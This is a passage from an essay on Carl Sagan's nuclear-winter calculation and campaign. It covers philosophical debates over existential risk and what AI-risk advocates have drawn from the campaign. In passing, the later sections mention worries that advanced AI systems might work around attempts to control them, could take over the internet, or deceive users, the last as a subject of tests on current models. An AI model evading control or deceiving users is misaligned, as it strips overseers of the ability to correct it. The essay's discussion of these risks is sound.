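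Bostrom openly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person would have existed anyway. Together these assumptions amount to the total view, which Parfit had avoided relying on. Bostrom derives from it a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He describes it as a rule of thumb and admits in a note that very small chances and infinite values raise unsolved problems.

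Sagan's advice was more modest, since he thought the worst case most worth contemplating when its probability was "not extremely small". Bostrom doesn't think the danger is small either. In 2002 he thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, and by 2013 he was reporting 10% to 20% for this century as a typical estimate. But in his calculation, the difference that one person's action makes may be extremely small. Nobody could observe a change of a millionth of a percentage point, or tell whether a well-meant project had lowered or raised the risk by that amount. By contrast, inspectors could check the 90% cut in warheads that Sagan was asking for by counting them.

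Many people would also reject the assumption that timing is irrelevant. Baum cites a study in which people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8% a year. Sagan's assumptions imply 50 million births a year. At a constant 8%, all future births, however long they continued, would count for about 625 million present lives, and extinction would be about 11 times worse than Sagan's smaller war instead of a million times worse. This extrapolation is rough because people's discount rates seem to fall over longer periods. The same study found a rate of 25% for lives saved in 20 years. It is hard to see why a death should matter less because it happens later, but if the task is to persuade voters, their discount rates matter even if they are mistaken.

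Baum accepts the argument from the far future, but he thinks most precautions can be justified without it, because nearly all the catastrophes on his list could happen soon and many of the measures against them bring other benefits. Sagan had also argued without relying on the far future when he warned that a large first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests.

### What Ord took from Sagan

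Sagan's influence is clearest in the work of Toby Ord. Ord (2020) opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* with the passage from *Pale Blue Dot* and writes of "our time of perils" before naming the period the Precipice. Later in the chapter he quotes Sagan's remark that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". In an interview that year, Ord said that his central idea drew on the work of others and that some of the framing came particularly from Sagan. He also said that Sagan had earlier put the question of technology in the same way.

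Ord turned Sagan's story about planets in general into a claim about one period of human history, which began with the first atomic explosion in 1945. His best guess is that humanity faced about a 1 in 100 risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century, and he puts the existential risk this century at about 1 in 6. He expects the risk to keep rising if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war, Sagan's subject, at only about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years, compared with 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence.

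Ord also gives five moral grounds for concern. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, and it would prevent a future that might be far better than the present. It would betray the past generations who built what we have inherited. A civilisation, like a person, can have virtues such as prudence and patience, and running such risks shows a lack of them. Finally, if there is no other intelligent life, humanity's survival may have significance for the universe as a whole.

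Sagan's other measures of loss, such as culture, science and the meaning of our ancestors' lives, overlap with several of these. But Ord is concerned with what we owe our ancestors, not with what their lives would come to mean. He draws on the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Bostrom writes similarly of a duty to pass on our inheritance, and he quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who called the future of humanity "a vast project" in a 1989 discussion of Parfit's book. Adams's phrase is very close to Sagan's "human enterprise", but such ideas are much older than any of these writers. Ord's acknowledgement in the interview covers only the framing and the point about wisdom, so the overlap in moral grounds is best treated as a resemblance.

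In the same interview, Ord said that arguments from very small probabilities of very large benefits convince some people and leave others entirely unconvinced. He wanted a case that could also rest on the past. In this respect, his book is closer to the two sentences Sagan added after his calculation than to Bostrom's figures in powers of ten.

### Would the danger ever pass?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that high estimates of risk, such as Ord's, undermine the case for reducing it. If the risk stays at one in six every century, the chance of surviving this century is 5/6, the chance of also surviving the next is 25/36, and so on. These chances add up to five, so humanity can expect about five more centuries. With Sagan's population of five billion and lives of 100 years, that is 25 billion lives, one twenty-thousandth of his 500 trillion.

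Removing all the risk from this century would raise the expected total from five centuries to six, a gain of only five billion lives, because every later century would be as dangerous as before. In Thorstad's simplest model, cutting this century's risk by some fraction is worth that fraction of one century's value, however high the risk is. In another version, each century is better than the one before by a fixed amount. The value of the cut is then *fv/r*, where *f* is the fraction removed, *v* the value of the present century and *r* the risk per century. Someone who thinks the risk is 100 times greater than Thorstad does should therefore value the same fractional cut 100 times less.

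The large number holds only if the risk falls a long way and stays low. The table shows how much future a constant level of risk allows, again assuming Sagan's population.

| Risk per century | Expected centuries | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 25 billion |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 | 500 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 50 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 | 500 trillion |

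The third row corresponds to the million years that Ord gives for a typical mammal species. To reach Sagan's total, humanity would therefore have to bring its own inventions under control and also become ten times safer from natural causes than other mammals have been, and it would have to do so fairly soon. If the one-in-six risk lasted for ten centuries, the chance of getting through would be 16%, and the expected number of lives after the perils would still be 80 trillion. If it lasted for a hundred centuries, the chance would be about 1 in 80 million, and the expected number would fall to about six million.

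Ord expects the risk to fall because he thinks its present level is unsustainable and so cannot last more than a few centuries. That is true, but as he acknowledges, it could end through extinction. Bostrom gives more direct reasons for thinking that an advanced civilisation would be safe. Once people live in many self-sufficient colonies, a disaster on one planet cannot kill them all. There would also be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee dangers. Sagan, too, thought that a civilisation must settle other worlds to last, because asteroids sooner or later threaten every planet.

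Thorstad doubts that space settlement will come soon enough to help. Distance would also be poor protection against the danger Ord ranks highest, hostile artificial intelligence, which could cross space as well as people could. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. If humanity keeps drawing without effective global coordination, it may eventually pick a black ball, a technology that lets almost anyone cause enormous destruction and that nobody can defend against. He concedes that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone would create its own existential risk, because a repressive regime could use it to stay in power permanently.

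The absence of any sign of other civilisations, which Bostrom discusses in his earlier paper, is also evidence about humanity's prospects, but it is ambiguous. Perhaps almost all civilisations destroy themselves in Sagan's time of perils, once they reach a certain level of technology. Or perhaps intelligent life almost never evolves, in which case the absence of others has no bearing on our prospects. What biologists know about evolution on Earth fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

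Defenders of the large number can reply that they don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. If there is a 1% chance that it will soon fall to 1 in 100,000 per century, the expected future contains about five trillion lives, 200 times as many as at a constant one in six. Ord is much more hopeful than that. In the interview he gave about a three-quarters chance that the present is a decisive period of the kind he describes. The reply is sound, and Thorstad has not shown the future to be small. But it makes the value of reducing risk today depend on the chance of achieving a level of safety that no technological civilisation is known to have reached. The lower someone puts that chance, the more the argument relies on the kind of long shot Ord had hoped to avoid.

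### Does the population recover?

For his smaller war, Sagan counted only the deaths, which assumes that the population later returns to the level it would have reached without the war. The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question assumptions of this kind. They argue that in standard population models, measures other than preventing extinction can also do lasting good, and can be at least as cost-effective.

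The simplest case is a population in which births are always proportional to the number of people. If a war kills 500 million out of five billion, every later generation is 10% smaller than it would have been. Over Sagan's ten million years, the smaller war would prevent 50 trillion future lives, and extinction would prevent 500 trillion. Sagan's opponents had said that the difference was one order of magnitude, and on this model they were right, even with all the unborn included. Parfit's comparison would also be reversed, because the war that kills 99% of people would prevent 99% of future lives.

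Few people would expect births to stay proportional to population for ten million years. Food and land limit population, and a population below its limit tends to grow back. Bostrom points out that the two world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely register on a graph of world population. But the graph shows only that growth continued, and the population might still be smaller today than it would have been without those deaths. A war could also lower the limit itself by permanently reducing the amount of fertile land, which could keep the population smaller for as long as people live on Earth. Sagan's factor of a million therefore depends on nearly complete recovery from the smaller war. If that war permanently lowered the population by just 0.1%, there would be 500 billion fewer future lives, and extinction would be only about a thousand times worse than the war.

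### Whose idea of a good future?

Existential-risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the "techno-utopian approach" that they say dominates their field. This approach combines the total view with a strong priority for the far future and the hope that technology will transform human beings. They argue that a small, unrepresentative group holds these views and has written them into the field's basic definitions. They want a wider range of people to decide which risks matter and what to do about them.

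Critics can find good examples in Bostrom's early work. Bostrom counts it as an existential disaster if humanity survives but never develops into a "posthuman" civilisation of technologically enhanced beings. A peaceful and contented world that stayed at today's level of technology forever would qualify, though many people would be glad to live in it. He also argues that a powerful country might have to attack another pre-emptively to stop it from developing a sufficiently dangerous technology without proper controls. A government that accepted his estimate of the stakes could use this reasoning to justify a wide range of actions.

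By 2013 Bostrom had answers to some of this. He grants that the concept of existential risk is partly a value judgement, and warns that governments could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties. He also suggests that people who are unsure what a good future would be should keep their options open, which requires them to survive. This is a strong reason to avoid extinction but a weaker reason to regard a permanent halt in technology as a catastrophe, because people who had thought about the options and did not want them would lose little.

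This criticism applies less to Sagan's calculation, because it does not depend on space colonies or enhanced descendants. But he also added up lives, so Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the total view applies to him as much as to Bostrom.

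## The 2020s: what people working on AI risk have learned from the campaign

Philosophers have examined Sagan's calculation in great detail, but people who work on AI risk have written little about his campaign, even though they often draw on nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and sorts them into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. None of these areas is about how scientists should warn the public, and the search terms she lists include "arms control" and "atoms for peace" but not "nuclear winter".

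The physicist Leo Szilard does feature. Before the atomic bomb existed, he tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, nearly the opposite of what Sagan did. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts in 2015 and found that he had at best limited or ambiguous success.

### The campaign as a model

The Future of Life Institute gave its *Future Of Life Award 2022* to eight people for developing the science of nuclear winter and making it widely known. The institute is a non-profit that works on AI and nuclear risk, and its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Besides Sagan, the winners included his TTAPS co-authors Richard Turco and Brian Toon, the Soviet climate modeller Georgiy Stenchikov, and Jeannie Peterson, the journal editor who had commissioned Crutzen and Birks's article on smoke.

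The institute's main reason for the award was that the discovery, once scientists on both sides accepted it, helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to cut their arsenals. It also hoped to revive public interest in nuclear winter while governments were meeting to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It made no comparison with AI when explaining the award. Jones (2022), in *FLI August 2022 Newsletter*, reports that Tegmark chaired a panel at the ceremony on how the scientists had communicated their findings, with Sagan's widow Ann Druyan among the speakers. The newsletter advertises fellowships for AI safety research as a separate item.

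Tegmark had come closer to a comparison seven years earlier. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), he offers the nuclear-winter scientists as an example of how a few idealistic people can do a great deal of good. He ends by arguing that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, humanity should plan ahead, because it may get only one chance. But the example takes up two sentences, and he does not suggest that AI researchers should copy the campaign. When he writes about people ignoring the dangers of AI, he prefers a different comparison. Harrison Dupré's *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"* describes an essay in which Tegmark likens the situation to the film *Don't Look Up*, a satire about astronomers whose warning of an approaching comet is ignored.

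Tegmark and his institute say that Reagan and Gorbachev both credited nuclear winter with helping to bring about the cuts. The evidence is weaker than that, particularly for Reagan. Gorbachev's later remarks suggest that a few scientists can influence a leader who is already looking for reasons to disarm. That is encouraging, but Tegmark needs the equivalent warning about AI to change the minds of people who want to press ahead.

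Beard and Bronson's chapter *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023) gives the fullest account of what the campaign might teach. It covers existential risk in general, with AI as one of several examples. They think nuclear winter may be the case where scientists' concern about such risks most directly influenced global policy. From this and other episodes, they conclude that scientists must model disasters too destructive to wait for, publish the results and argue for them in public, even when that is controversial. They particularly value work across political divides, and they want closer ties with grassroots movements, including some that practise civil disobedience.

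Beard and Bronson also warn that the public wants to know exactly how large a risk is and when the disaster might happen, which the science usually can't establish. They say this demand has encouraged some people to make claims that later proved wrong. They name nobody, but Sagan's forecast about the Kuwait oil fires fits the description. They consider the problem serious and say that few people in the field address it directly, though they do not solve it themselves.

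### Doubts about Sagan's reasoning

The best-known criticism from people concerned with AI is much slighter. It is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. The commenter found the campaign interesting but doubted that anyone should copy all of it. They suspected that Sagan had not reasoned well, because scientists were still divided over nuclear winter, some people thought the first study had been deliberately slanted towards alarm, and the Kuwait fires had not had the predicted effects. The commenter called this a low-confidence view based mostly on Wikipedia.

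The suspicion that Sagan was deliberately biased is only partly fair, since he told readers of *Foreign Affairs* about the corrections he had left out. He was less open with *Parade*'s much larger readership, which is harder to defend.

Another participant replied that a new field is bound to make mistakes that later look naive. The participant would still rather celebrate Sagan than Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and who won the Future of Life Award in 2018. Others can learn more from Sagan's example, the participant argued, because he chose to act in a complicated situation, while Petrov happened to be on duty.

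Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, drew a more practical lesson in passing in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*). He said that because Sagan was also an anti-war activist, some people, particularly in the military, might suspect that the choices built into the models were biased. Shulman had therefore recommended funding more research on nuclear winter, especially work that would show the theory was wrong if it was. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute announced grants for research on several topics, including fuel loads and urban fires, which are among the most disputed inputs to the models.

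### Is AI more like nuclear winter than nuclear war?

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack objected to the comparison with nuclear war in *Today's AI Threat* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024). They argue that people who equate AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack are relying on an early Cold War picture of nuclear war. Scientists later learned that much of the harm from a nuclear war could come indirectly, as damage spread from one global system to another. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think the threat from AI is more like this, and give as examples disinformation that sows distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.

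They fear that the comparison with nuclear attack will revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. If they are right, governments would need to limit the harm that existing systems do and make institutions better able to withstand it, as well as trying to prevent a single decisive event. Recent climate research fits this view better than Sagan's own work did, because it gives little support to the idea of a safe threshold.

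The comparison fails in other respects. Nuclear winter would follow from a single event, a war, which political leaders could choose not to start. No single event sets off disinformation and polarisation, and AI is only one of their causes. Nuclear winter is also an odd example to use against apocalyptic thinking, since it was the finding that led Sagan to take extinction seriously. The researchers who signed the 2023 statement worry about AI systems that might work around attempts to control them. Soot does not respond to what people do about it, and neither a nuclear attack nor its effect on the climate helps much in thinking about that risk.

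### The warnings of 2026

AI researchers' warnings became much more prominent in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, quotes his charge that both companies are "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI, and wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

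Franzen, a technology journalist, believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AIs to fight back. He is more worried about people using AI to harm each other. His first argument depends on the idea that intelligence brings good values with it, which is one of the main ideas AI safety researchers doubt.

There is no sign that Coxon, Hubinger or the letter's signatories took Sagan as their model. Coxon and Hubinger helped develop the technology they were warning about, whereas Sagan did not build nuclear weapons, and his opponents could present him as an astronomer who had strayed into politics. This difference matters if the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* is right that efforts to reduce a global risk often depend on support from people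 who stand to lose by them. The paper compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids, but its nuclear example is the race to build the bomb rather than the campaign against it.

### What could critics rerun?

Anyone who doubted TTAPS could change its published assumptions or build a better model, as Thompson and Schneider did within three years. AI risk has no equivalent model, though Tegmark has tried to supply one. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he urged companies to follow the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the safety calculations before the first nuclear test in 1945, when some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark said his own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Such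 a calculation is more useful than a bare opinion because other people can check it and change its inputs. But Compton could rely on established equations for nuclear reactions, and none exist for the behaviour of an AI far more capable than today's, so the result depends on the modeller's assumptions.

Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he and Tegmark are estimating different things. Tegmark's 90% applies if someone builds a highly advanced AI, while Hubinger's 10% also depends on whether that happens within a decade. Researchers can repeat experiments on current AI models, such as tests of whether they deceive users, and still disagree about what the results imply for more powerful models.

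A model of AI risk would not necessarily end the argument. Forty years of increasingly detailed nuclear winter simulations have not settled how much soot would reach the stratosphere. But both sides have at least learned from them which measurements would help, and people in the public debate about AI extinction have not yet worked that out.

### Testing the lessons against the record

Scientists can follow Beard and Bronson's advice to go public without doing it as early as Sagan did. Beard and Bronson suggest that Sagan's poor health may have influenced his timing, as may the example of his ally in the campaign, the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose *The Population Bomb* had been a popular success. By publishing in *Parade* first, Sagan went public perhaps eight weeks sooner but gave critics a lasting complaint. Nothing in the later history suggests that he needed those weeks. An AI researcher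 who believes that a dangerous model is about to be released has a better reason to hurry, but can still state how strong the evidence is.

Sagan's fame brought the campaign an audience that his colleagues could not have reached, but it also tied the theory to his reputation, so his mistake about Kuwait damaged both. Warnings about AI now come from many people, including the scientists in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), so one person's failed forecast should do less harm. Amodei's remark about the internet still carries a similar risk to Sagan's about Kuwait. Both men said only that something could happen within a fairly short time, but if AI does not take over the internet by the autumn of 2027, opponents will probably quote Amodei's remark as a failed forecast.

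Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action on AI. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. But in a September 2026 poll that Franzen cites, 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and one commentator saw a year's worth of change in a week. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions, however, and people who are worried may not act. Sagan also reached millions of people without persuading Washington. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (2023) describes a government that ignored the scientists' claims, and notes that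 people have used the uncertainty about nuclear winter to justify doing nothing.

Some writers on AI draw their lesson from mass movements instead. The forum post *Effective AI Outreach* credits the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Nuclear Freeze movement with creating the pressure that led to treaties. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety experts may have raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear and anger into political action. Sagan did not have to build such a coalition, because large disarmament movements already existed when he began. His campaign is therefore poor evidence that a scientific warning can succeed without a mass movement.

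A policy based on a finding can depend on the finding's weakest part. Sagan based his call for a 90% cut in warheads on a threshold that Thompson and Schneider soon rejected. Tegmark made a similar argument in 2015, when he proposed that no country should have more than 200 nuclear weapons, partly because 200 was at or above the threshold for a catastrophic cold spell. He also argued that additional weapons add almost nothing to deterrence, and that argument doesn't depend on the climate estimate. The July 2026 letter is less vulnerable to this problem because its signatories asked for the means to slow AI development without tying the request to a calculated danger level.

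The most promising part of the campaign for people working on AI risk may be its work with Soviet scientists. KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022) recounts that Stenchikov helped publish the first Soviet confirmation of nuclear winter, which extended the American models to three dimensions and included the heat that the oceans retain. The Soviet work was not a fully independent test, and a climate model cannot show whether burning cities would produce as much smoke as its users assume. But the Soviet work made the theory harder for Moscow to dismiss as American propaganda, and Gorbachev later mentioned both countries' models.

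American and Chinese scientists would find this harder to repeat with AI. The physics of smoke was not secret, but much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from systems that companies and governments want to protect. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Governments also need a reason to accept what the scientists find. Sagan could tell both superpowers that a large first strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests. The corresponding claim about AI is that a country could lose control of a system it had built to gain an advantage. Scientists in both countries would have to find evidence for this claim that their own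 governments believed.
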